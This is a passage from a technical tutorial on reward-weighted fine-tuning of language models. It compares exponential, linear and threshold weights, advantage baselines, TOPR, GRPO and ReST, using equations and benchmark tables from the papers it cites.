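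The normalizer Z differs between prompts, and a developer has to estimate it or leave it out. Dividing each weight by the average weight in a batch of n responses trains the model toward the soft best-of-n distribution, in which no response can become more than n times likelier in one round. Leaving Z out removes that limit, but some prompts can then dominate training. At T = 0.25, a prompt whose responses all score 0.4 higher than another's gets about five times the total weight, perhaps only because it is easier.

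### Which way the divergence runs

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target, but it minimises KL(model, tilted), with the two distributions in the opposite order. The order matters only if the model can't match the target exactly, in which case it determines what kind of error the model makes.

KL(tilted, model) becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a response that has substantial weight. The fitted model therefore spreads over everything that received weight, even if this means it also produces some responses that received none. KL(model, tilted) heavily penalises responses that received no weight, but it can stay small when the model covers only some of the good ones.

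For example, suppose a travel question has two correct answers of equal weight, "the train at 9" and "the bus at 11", and a very limited model has to choose the vehicle and the time independently. It minimizes KL(tilted, model) by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so half its answers are a train at 11 or a bus at 9, neither of which exists. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas always answering "the train at 9" would make it infinite. Under KL(model, tilted), the even mixture has infinite divergence, and always answering "the train at 9" has a divergence of 0.69 nats.

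Peters and Schaal encountered this problem with a robot arm, where many different motor commands can produce the same movement but the average of two valid commands may be invalid. They divided the arm's range of positions into small regions, within which averages remain valid, and fitted a separate controller in each. A language model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, so it can match trains with their times much better than the model in the example. The problem is more likely when the link between the parts of a good answer is too subtle for the model to learn from the available samples.

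### Linear, exponential and 0/1 weights

A weight can be any non-negative function of the score. Linear weights equal r itself, while 0/1 weights keep every response above a cut-off and drop the rest. The table shows the four responses' weights under several of these functions, scaled to add up to 1.

| Weights | Scored 1.0 | Scored 0.8 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 0.1 | Weighted mean score | Effective sample size |
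|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, T = 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 3.6 |
| Exponential, T = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| Exponential, T = 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| Exponential, T = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| Exponential, T = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Linear | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
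| 0/1, cut-off 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 3.0 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Linear weights are close to exponential ones here at T = 0.5, but the two respond differently when the scores change. Doubling every score leaves linear weights unchanged after scaling, while exponential weights shift further toward the highest-scoring samples. Adding 10 to every score doesn't affect exponential weights, but it makes linear weights almost equal, at 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Linear weights therefore need scores with a meaningful zero, such as probabilities of being correct. Many reward models give scores with an arbitrary zero, and some of those scores are negative. Linear weights can't be used with negative scores unless the developer shifts the scale.

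If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, linear and 0/1 weights are identical. Exponential weights still give wrong answers a little weight. At T = 0.25, a wrong answer gets 1/54.6 of the weight of a correct one.

### Effective sample size

The last column of the table measures how much data is left after weighting. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

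The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. At T = 0.25, the four unscaled weights add up to 88.0 and their squares to about 3,640, so the effective sample size is 88.0²/3,640, or about 2.1. The training signal from these four responses is therefore about as noisy as that from two equally weighted ones.

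As T falls, the top response takes nearly all the weight and the effective sample size approaches 1. The method then becomes training on the best of n, the procedure used in training Llama 2.

For large batches, the effective sample size is about n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation that also governs how fast soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution. With percentile scores, this equals 2nT·tanh(1/(2T)), or about 2nT when T is small. A batch of 64 responses has an effective sample size of about 31 at T = 0.25, 13 at T = 0.1 and 6 at T = 0.05.

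Training for several rounds at a higher T can avoid this loss. Ten rounds at T = 1 have the same final target as one round at T = 0.1, but each can start with a higher effective sample size. However, every round requires a new set of samples.

The effective sample size can also shrink during training if the weights depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues analyse dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each example by the probability that the model currently assigns it. Examples with higher probability get more weight, and training on them raises their probability further, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. After training this way on 10,000 medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 29.2% on medical tests, down from 31.4% before training. Adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting point raised the average to 42.0%. Reward weights do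 not have this feedback within a round, because the scores stay fixed while the model trains.

### What non-negative weights leave out

A response with zero weight drops out of the training loss, while a small positive weight still raises a response's probability slightly. Non-negative weights never directly lower a response's probability, so a bad response becomes less likely only when other responses gain probability, since the total must stay at 1.

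That would be enough if the model could set every response's probability separately, but in a real network, responses share parameters. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may be identical until the last line, where one contains an error. Training on the correct solution also raises the probability of the text it shares with the wrong one, and nothing in the loss penalizes the error.

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) compare dropping bad responses with training on them using negative weights. Dropping them keeps training stable because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so the objective has an upper bound. With negative weights, the model can increase the objective without limit by pushing a bad response's probability towards zero, which eventually damages the model unless the developer adds a safeguard. But dropping bad responses wastes the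 computation used to generate them, especially on hard problems, where almost every response is bad. It also keeps the model closer to the distribution that supplied the samples, so the model can make less progress before it needs new ones.

If all the sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to training with 0/1 weights. With exponential weights scaled to add up to 1 for each prompt, the wrong answers get equal weights, and the model is trained to imitate them. If the answers came from the current model, this training has no effect on average, but it adds noise.

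### Tests against policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods, the usual alternative, estimate the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest, take a step and then draw new samples. When a model trains on its own fresh samples, the first step of linear reward weighting points in the same direction. The methods differ when reward-weighted regression keeps fitting the old samples, and when the policy-gradient method subtracts the average reward, which gives below-average responses negative weights. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, subtracts the average within each group of responses to the same prompt.

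*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) compares RAFT with three policy-gradient methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In each iteration, the model generated four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. RAFT fine-tunes only on the correct responses, which is the same as linear reward weighting when scores are simply right or wrong. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, while PPO reached 52.5%, REINFORCE 53.9% and GRPO 56.3%.

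Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT++, which, like GRPO, corrects for the model's drift from the version that generated the samples and limits the size of each update. It reached 56.1%, almost as high as GRPO, so part of RAFT's gap to GRPO was unrelated to bad responses.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, studied the same question in isolation by running GRPO with all negative weights set to zero. They trained three small models on 1,800 school-level mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The table shows their averages over five English mathematics benchmarks beside the RAFT++ results, which are for the 7B and 3B models.

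| Model | Before training (%) | Non-negative weights (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.2 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.8 | 17.0 | 25.6 |

(For the 1B model before training, Carrino and colleagues print an average of 13.4, but their five scores average 17.2.)

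Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential, but their results strongly support this only for the smallest model. Without negative feedback, that model ended up worse than it had started, while the other two lost 1.6 and 0.3 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that restricting GRPO to correct answers made little difference on science questions, with either 8 or 1,024 training samples. Ignoring bad responses therefore usually lowers final accuracy only slightly, but occasionally causes a serious failure.

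Training on correct responses alone more clearly reduces the variety of the model's output. Xiong and colleagues found that this method was faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations. Then the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, dropped quickly, and GRPO overtook it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared several variants of GRPO and found that entropy collapsed most severely when training left out all negative weights.

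This probably happens because few responses are sampled per prompt. Four responses may include only one of several correct approaches. The next model then uses that approach more often and is more likely to sample it again, while approaches that are never sampled get no weight. This explanation is consistent with the projection argument, by which the fitted model should spread over everything that has weight. With right-or-wrong scores, exact updates would keep all correct answers in their original proportions.

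These tests all use checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about exponential weights on graded scores. Du and colleagues came closer to testing this when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with exponential weights on a fixed set of 8,500 examples and compared it with GRPO, which generated new responses throughout training. With exponential weights, the average reward on prompts testing helpfulness and harmlessness rose from 39.95 to 67.25, compared with 68.23 for GRPO, and an epoch took 42 minutes instead of nearly three hours. The same reward model supplied the weights and the final scores, so the comparison measures only proxy reward.

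The paper's printed estimate of Z also has a problem. It multiplies each term by the reference model's probability of the response, but an average over samples from that model should not include this factor. For long responses, the factor would make a response's own term much larger than the rest, so the reward would cancel out of the weight. The result is good evidence that low-compute fine-tuning on fixed data can nearly match GRPO on proxy reward, but weaker evidence for exact exponential weighting.

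In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) compared exponential and 0/1 weights on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The rewards were small file size, large file size and a predicted aesthetic rating. The two weightings performed about equally well, and policy gradients clearly beat both on all three rewards for the same number of reward evaluations. But Black and colleagues point out that diffusion models provide only an approximate log-likelihood, which undermines the derivation of reward-weighted regression. Language models compute the log-likelihood exactly, so there is less reason to expect policy gradients to have such a large advantage with them.

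## Training with advantage weights

With raw exponential weights, easy prompts can dominate training. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score 0.9 and 0.7, and two responses to a hard prompt score 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.25, the easy prompt's responses get weights of 36.6 and 16.4, while the hard prompt's get 3.3 and 1.5. The worse response to the easy prompt counts about five times as much as the better response to the hard one, and the easy prompt's total weight is eleven times the hard prompt's.

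Subtracting a baseline from the reward before computing the weight fixes this fault. The baseline is a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. If it is the expected reward for the prompt, the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. The mean rewards here are 0.8 and 0.2, so the two responses to each prompt have advantages of 0.1 and −0.1, and weights of 1.49 and 0.67. Within each prompt, the better response still has 2.2 times the weight of the other, so only the balance between prompts changes.

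One drawback is that the hard prompt's better answer, which scored 0.3, now counts as much as the answer that scored 0.9, even if an answer that scores 0.3 is poor. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a fix by Garg and Venkatesh, who never let the baseline fall below a minimum acceptable reward. With exponential weights and a minimum of 0.5, the weights of the hard prompt's answers would drop to 0.45 and 0.20.

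### From constrained improvement to weighted regression

Peng and colleagues derived advantage weights by asking how far a model can improve on the one that generated its data without moving too far from it. Write p for the distribution that generated the samples, q for the new one and V for the expected reward under p. They maximise

average of (r − V) under q, subject to KL(q, p) ≤ ε.

A Lagrange multiplier T turns the limit into a price, and the problem becomes to maximise

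average of (r − V) under q + T · (ε − KL(q, p)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a solution proportional to p × exp((r − V)/T). A tighter limit ε corresponds to a higher T, but Peng and colleagues fix T in advance.

For a single prompt, this is the tilted distribution, because V is constant and cancels when the probabilities are normalised to add up to 1. The baseline matters in practice because Peng and colleagues leave out each prompt's normaliser when they fit a network to the solution by the projection argument of the previous section. Without a baseline, this omission would produce the eleven-to-one imbalance above.

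The algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, repeats three steps:

1. Collect samples with the current model and add them to a buffer of older samples.
2. Fit a value function, which predicts the expected reward V, by least squares.
3. Fit the model to the samples in the buffer, weighting each log-probability by exp((r − V)/T).

Because the buffer holds samples from several past versions of the model, the divergence limit keeps the new version close to a mixture of those past versions. Peng and colleagues tried buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 samples. Small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower.

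### Weight clipping and the robot experiments

A single sample with a very large advantage can dominate an update, so Peng and colleagues cap every weight at 20. They used T = 0.05, so all samples with an advantage above 0.15 get the same weight.

The cap also limits how strongly a low temperature can favor the best responses. For the four responses that scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with a baseline of 0.6 and T = 0.1, the top weight would be 54.6. Capping it at 20 reduces the top response's share of the total from 88% to 72%. Clipping works properly only after the baseline has been subtracted. Applied to the raw weights in the opening example, the same cap would leave the easy prompt's two responses almost equal, at 20 and 16.4, and would not change the hard prompt's weights.

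Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and a lunar-landing game. The table gives the average final return over five runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a more complex method that was among the strongest of its time.

| Task | Reward weights | Advantage weights | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 1,161 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 4,920 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 1,391 | 2,769 |
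| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 695 | 8,048 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 2,617 | 5,805 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 229 | 121 | – |

The baseline explains only part of the gap between the first two columns. The version with advantage weights also reused old samples and estimated long-term reward with less noise. When Peng and colleagues removed these components one at a time, the baseline and the old samples mattered most. In a test of imitating recorded movements, the benefit of advantage weights varied widely with the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, they raised the score for a humanoid cartwheel from 0.03 to 0.78, but a trotting dog scored 0.86 with either kind of weight.

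### The exact baseline

The expected reward is a convenient baseline, but it only approximates the exact one. To match the tilted distribution, each weight must equal exp(r/T)/Z, where Z is the prompt's mean of exp(r/T). Subtracting a baseline b gives exp((r − b)/T), which is the same thing if

b = T · log(mean of exp(r/T)).

With this baseline, every prompt's weights average exactly 1. It approaches the highest reward as T goes to zero and the mean reward as T grows, as *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) notes. In between, a standard expansion gives

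b ≈ mean reward + variance of the reward / (2T),

so the mean is a good substitute as long as the standard deviation of the scores is well below T.

For the four responses at T = 0.25, the mean is 0.6 and the exact baseline is 0.77. Subtracting the mean gives weights of 4.95, 2.23, 0.67 and 0.14, which average 2.0, so the prompt gets twice the influence it should.

The error is largest when good answers are rare. Suppose answers score 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. With the mean score as the baseline and T = 0.25, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time has an average weight of 4.3, compared with 1.3 for a prompt that it solves 90% of the time. Raw weights favour easy prompts, but the mean baseline overcorrects here and favours hard ones. This extra emphasis on hard prompts is a side effect of the approximation, though a developer may welcome it.

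The exact baseline is harder to estimate because it requires several responses to the same prompt, and at a low temperature the estimate depends almost entirely on the best one. A value function fitted by least squares learns the mean reward instead, but it can use data with only one response per prompt.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) presents a method that estimates the exact baseline, b, before training, from a set of base-model samples for each prompt. It then trains the model by least squares to fit T·log(new probability/base probability) to r − b. The exact baseline matters more here because the target probabilities must add up to 1. If the four responses were the only possible ones and equally likely, using the mean as the baseline would make their target probabilities add up to 2.

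### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Even with a perfect baseline, positive weights may have no effect on what the model learns. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues proved this for advantage-weighted regression in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021). If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model flexible enough to fit them exactly will learn to repeat those actions with probability 1, whatever the weights, because the data contain no other action that could gain probability.

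They demonstrated the problem with a game in which a player has five moves to switch bits from 0 to 1. Advantage-weighted regression began to fail with only 8 bits, and with 20 to 30 it struggled to switch even one. A variant that evaluated several actions in each state still played well with 30 bits, which give the game about five billion states.

For a language model, the corresponding case is a dataset with one response per prompt. The weights still have some effect there, because real models do not fit such data exactly and what they learn from one prompt carries over to others. But the result is a good reason to sample several responses per prompt, especially if training makes many passes over a small dataset.

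### Baselines for language models

When each prompt has several responses, the simplest baseline is their mean reward, which needs no extra network. This mean is noisy when the group is small. It also includes the response's own reward, which multiplies each advantage by 1 − 1/n, a reduction of a quarter with four responses.

When each prompt has only one response, the developer can train a value function on the prompts. Baheti, Lu and colleagues did this in *Leftover Lunch* (2023) with A-LoL, a method that trains on existing data without generating new responses. They fine-tuned a model on the data to serve as a reference, then added a small network that predicts the reference model's expected reward from the prompt. They subtracted this prediction from each response's reward to get its advantage, and discarded every response with a negative advantage.

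For the rest, the weight is the advantage itself, not its exponential. The standard version multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the reference model, clipped to between 0.1 and 1.9. Training broke down completely without clipping. Other versions omit the ratio, replace it with a KL penalty or apply it to each token separately. The method also samples responses in proportion to their advantage, so according to the printed pseudocode, a response's total influence grows with the square of its advantage.

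The main test used 143,000 conversations with an assistant, each with a response that people preferred and one that they rejected. Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the preferred responses only. They trained the value network on 280 examples in about ten minutes. A-LoL discarded about a third of the preferred responses. The table gives the average reward on test prompts, as scored by a larger reward model than the one used in training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from both responses in each pair.

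| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 |
| Further ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9 |
| Reward weights | 54.8 |
| Positive advantage weights | 56.4 |
| Reward weights with probability ratio | 55.1 |
| Positive advantage weights with probability ratio | 57.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 |
| PPO | 48.0 |

Replacing rewards with positive advantages added 1.6 points without the probability ratio and 2.2 points with it. These gains are several times the typical variation between runs, but they combine the effects of using a baseline and discarding data. The discarded data were often bad; 26 of the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages were offensive or gave malicious advice.

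DPO scored slightly higher, but its responses were over 50% longer. Human judges rated the best A-LoL variant's outputs safer than the dataset's preferred responses 63% of the time, compared with 54% for DPO. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 examples, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A test on Reddit replies shows more clearly how the method handles poor data. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. The best variant raised the reward from 2.93 to 3.28 when trained on upvoted replies and from 2.87 to 3.18 when trained on downvoted ones. It discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. Training and testing used the same five scores, so this result measures only proxy reward.

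### Signed advantages

Exponentiated advantages are always positive, while policy-gradient methods such as GRPO use signed advantages. The four responses have signed advantages of 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5, so training with these methods directly lowers the probability of the last two.

The two kinds of weight are closely related. When an advantage A is small compared with T, exp(A/T) is about 1 + A/T. The constant term is ordinary fine-tuning on every sample, and A/T is a signed weight. On fresh samples from the current model, the fine-tuning term has no effect on average, so both kinds of weight push the model in the same direction. On older samples, it pulls the model back toward the distribution that generated them. Signed advantages lack this pull, so the model can keep lowering the probability of an old bad response without limit, which is the instability described in the previous section.

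Le Roux and colleagues show exactly how the baseline affects this. For training on old samples with signed weights, subtracting c from every reward adds

c · KL(sampling distribution, model)

to the objective. A negative c penalises distance from the sampling distribution, while a positive c rewards it. On fresh samples the term has no effect on the average update, which is why textbooks treat the baseline only as a way to reduce noise. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) makes a similar point about a method by Arnal and colleagues, which sets the baseline below the group mean. For the four responses, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.2 to every weight, which is the same as mixing in some ordinary fine-tuning.

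A low enough baseline guarantees stability, but in general it has to be as low as the worst reward. With a baseline that low, no weight is negative, so training no longer pushes down the probability of bad responses.

The least-squares method avoids this trade-off in another way, by limiting how far training lowers the probability of each bad response. With the exact baseline and T = 0.25, the response that scored 0.1 has an advantage of −0.67, so training lowers its probability only to about 7% of the original.

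### Tapering the push on bad responses

Le Roux and colleagues' own solution, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), weakens the push on a bad response as the response becomes rarer. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. A response with a positive reward keeps its full weight, while one with a negative reward has its weight multiplied by

current probability / probability when sampled,

capped at 1. Once a wrong answer has become a hundred times rarer, the push against it is a hundred times weaker. In effect, the penalty is proportional to the answer's current probability. Since this cannot fall below zero, the model can't gain without limit by suppressing the answer.

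Standard importance sampling applies the same ratio to good responses. The model then learns slowly from correct answers that it rarely gives, so TOPR does not apply the ratio to them. Experiments in *BAPO* (2025) support this unequal treatment at the level of tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text. Including more low-probability tokens with positive advantages in the updates improved performance, while including more with negative advantages worsened it and made the output lose variety faster.

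Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. They generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, scored them +1 or −1, and trained on this fixed set for one pass. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its outputs contained no readable answer. PPO soon stopped improving because it stops training on samples whose probability has changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better but was still much less accurate than TOPR. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR.

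In a harsher test, 60% of the samples were wrong and the usual limit on the size of updates was a hundred times looser. TOPR still improved on the base model. With standard importance sampling, the share of bad solutions rose to 31%, compared with 12% for the base model.

The same experiments suggest that the mean may not be the best baseline. When a share p of a group's answers is correct and rewards are 1 and 0, the mean baseline gives each correct answer a weight of 1 − p and each wrong one −p, so correct and wrong answers always have the same total weight, p(1 − p). Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline and found that accuracy was highest when correct answers made up only 10–20% of the total weight. This result comes from TOPR, whose taper makes heavy negative weights safe. Without the taper, the same baseline would make training on old samples less stable.

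The choice of data can also shift the balance. Over several rounds of training, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method worked less well in early rounds on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where correct solutions were too scarce to discard.

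### Mixing expert answers with the model's own

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces group fine-tuning, which combines signed advantages with expert demonstrations. Each prompt has eight responses: one from an expert, three from a stronger model and four from the model in training. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a token's probability is below a threshold, the method also multiplies the token's weight by that probability. A threshold of about 0.7 worked best. Like TOPR, this reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of tokens that are already unlikely, but it also slows learning from unlikely tokens in good answers.

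The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each component removed.

| Version | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.2 | 46.5 | 23.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.3 | 60.7 | 24.6 |
| Token weights only | 35.8 | 63.9 | 26.6 |
| Group advantages only | 42.8 | 66.0 | 27.8 |
| Both | 46.1 | 70.5 | 30.5 |

Both components help, and the group advantages help more. GRPO reached 66.0% on MATH without the expert and teacher answers. In a separate comparison over three benchmarks, two outside answers and six of the model's own gave an average of 45.6%, while eight outside answers gave 24.8%. A likely reason is that eight mostly correct answers have nearly the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves little signal.

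Gan and colleagues say group fine-tuning consistently beats all the baselines, but their results include exceptions. On DeepSeekMath-7B, it scored 44.8% on MATH, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 46.5%. Their evidence for greater diversity is also doubtful. It is a table meant to show the chance that at least one of 128 or 256 samples is correct. That chance cannot fall as the number of samples grows, yet every method's average is lower at 256 than at 128, and the figures for group fine-tuning closely match its single-sample accuracy. The table probably shows average accuracy instead.

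Wen, He and colleagues use a baseline more sparingly in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026). They train only on expert answers, each weighted by 1 minus the model's current success rate on the prompt. Since a correct answer has a reward of 1, this weight is its advantage over the model's own attempts, and it is never negative. Two attempts per prompt are enough for a rough estimate of the success rate, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0.

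They trained three Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics questions and tested them on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | Before training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Self-weighted (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 1.7B | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 4B | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

Advantage weighting raised the 1.7B model only one point above the untrained model. Most of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from the fact that ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse. GRPO did better on the two smaller models but used eight attempts per prompt.

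Wen and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the weights themselves or only from smaller updates. On the 0.6B model, random weights with the same average gave 21.4% on MATH-500, while success-rate weights gave 24.0%. The difference is 13 problems on the model that benefited least, so it is only weak evidence that the weights work by singling out the prompts the model has not yet learned.

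## Filtering by threshold or quantile

When the weights are 0 or 1, the developer filters the responses by score and fine-tunes as usual on those that remain. This requires no temperature, baseline or value function.

Suppose the filter keeps the top share α of the base model's responses to a prompt. Together, these responses had a probability of α. After filtering, their probabilities must add up to 1, which means dividing each one by α:

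density ratio = 1/α above the cut-off, 0 below it.

The ratio is the same for every kept response, whether it came first or barely passed. Keeping the top fraction α of responses gives a mean percentile of 1 − α/2, or 0.875 for the top quarter, which is the same as for best-of-7. A batch of n responses leaves αn equally weighted examples. Exponential weights are no more data-efficient. On percentile scores at T = 0.125, they also give a mean percentile of 0.875, and their effective sample size is n/4, the same as for keeping the top quarter.

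The sharp step appears only with large batches. Keeping one response out of four is best-of-4, which makes a median response half as likely as under the base model. Keeping two out of eight makes it a quarter as likely, and with 16 out of 64 it is almost never kept.

### Three kinds of cut-off

An absolute threshold keeps every response that scores above a fixed number, whichever prompt it answers. A per-prompt quantile keeps the same top-scoring share of the responses to each prompt. Filtering by pooled share ranks the responses to all prompts in one list and keeps a fixed share from the top.

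The three methods can produce very different training sets from the same scores. Suppose four responses to an easy prompt score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and four responses to a hard prompt score 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The last column of the table gives the expected score over both prompts after training. We assume that these are the only possible responses, that each prompt's four responses are equally likely before training, and that the model fits the filtered data exactly. If filtering removes all of a prompt's responses, the model's distribution for that prompt stays the same.

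| Filter | Kept, easy prompt | Kept, hard prompt | Mean score of kept data | Expected score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | All four | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Absolute threshold of 0.75 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | None | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Top half per prompt | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Top half, pooled | All four | None | 0.84 | 0.57 |

The pooled filter drops the hard prompt entirely and keeps even the worst response to the easy one. This raises the training set's mean score from 0.57 to 0.84, but it doesn't select among responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing about which answers are better. The per-prompt filter produces a training set with a lower mean score but the largest real gain.

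The per-prompt filter has a different weakness. It sets no minimum standard, so it keeps half the responses to a prompt even if all of them are bad. An absolute threshold avoids this, but its strength varies from prompt to prompt. It makes each passing response only 1.33 times as likely when 75% of responses pass, but 100 times as likely when 1% pass. At a 1% pass rate, most small batches contain no passing response.

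### ReST

Google DeepMind's ReST is a filtering method with an absolute threshold that rises during training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied it to machine translation:

1. Fine-tune a model on human translations.
2. Sample many translations of each source sentence from the current model, and add the human translations to the set. This is the Grow step.
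3. Score every translation with a reward model and store the scores.
4. Keep the translations that score above a threshold, and fine-tune the model on them. This is the Improve step.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat step 4 with the same samples, starting from the model just trained.
6. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Gulcehre and colleagues scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and took their thresholds from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. In runs with fewer Improve steps, they skipped the lowest values. They also applied the threshold to the human translations.

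Sampling takes a lot of compute, so the method reuses each set of samples several times, raising the threshold each time. Each threshold keeps a subset of what the previous one kept, so a model that could fit the data exactly would learn the same thing if it trained only at the highest threshold, 0.99. The earlier steps matter because real models overfit small datasets quickly, and the highest threshold leaves the least data. For the same reason, Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step.

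They set the first threshold above the average reward, arguing that a model trained on above-average samples must improve on average. This is true for a single prompt but can fail when all prompts share one threshold. In the two-prompt example, a threshold of 0.6 is above the average of 0.57, but it keeps the same four responses as the pooled filter, and the model does not improve.

The experiments used three datasets. Web Domain is an internal Google dataset.

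| Dataset | Languages | Samples per sentence | Total samples | Improve steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 | 16 million | 5 |
| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million | 4 |
| Web Domain | English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million | 2 |

The average reward rose with each Improve step on all three datasets. The next table gives the results for IWSLT 2014, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

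| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Training on the model's own unfiltered samples added only one point, so almost all of the gain came from the filter. The second Grow step added 5.3 points here, but only 0.8 on Web Domain. PPO gained little reward, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, dropped by nearly 8 points, while ReST's stayed the same.

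The Improve step can use training losses other than the one used in ordinary fine-tuning. Gulcehre and colleagues tried three from reinforcement learning on fixed data: an actor-critic method, GOLD, and a variant of V-MPO with a learned value function and a KL penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next token, did worse than training on human translations alone.

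Human raters only partly agreed with the reward model. They scored translations from 0 to 6 and rated every ReST variant above the model trained on human translations, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model. They rated a single Grow step best, although a second raised the reward further. They also rated the V-MPO variant well despite its lower reward. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less accurate as translations diverge from the original model's. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score, regardless of translation quality.

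They also tested per-prompt cut-offs on IWSLT 2014, because a single threshold can leave hard sentences with no data. Reward rose with the percentile up to about the 90th and then levelled off. Another version set each sentence's threshold between its mean and maximum scores. For the four responses, with a mean of 0.6 and a maximum of 1.0, a threshold a quarter of the way from the mean to the maximum is 0.7, which keeps the top two. Both versions gave results similar to those of the single threshold. This may be because sentences in one translation dataset differ less in difficulty than mathematics problems do.

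### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) adapts ReST to problems with checkable answers. The method, ReST-EM, is named after the expectation-maximization argument for reward weights. To be kept, a mathematics solution must have the correct final answer, and a program must pass a set of tests. Because there are only two possible scores, raising the threshold would not change which samples are kept, so ReST-EM uses each set of samples for one round of fine-tuning.

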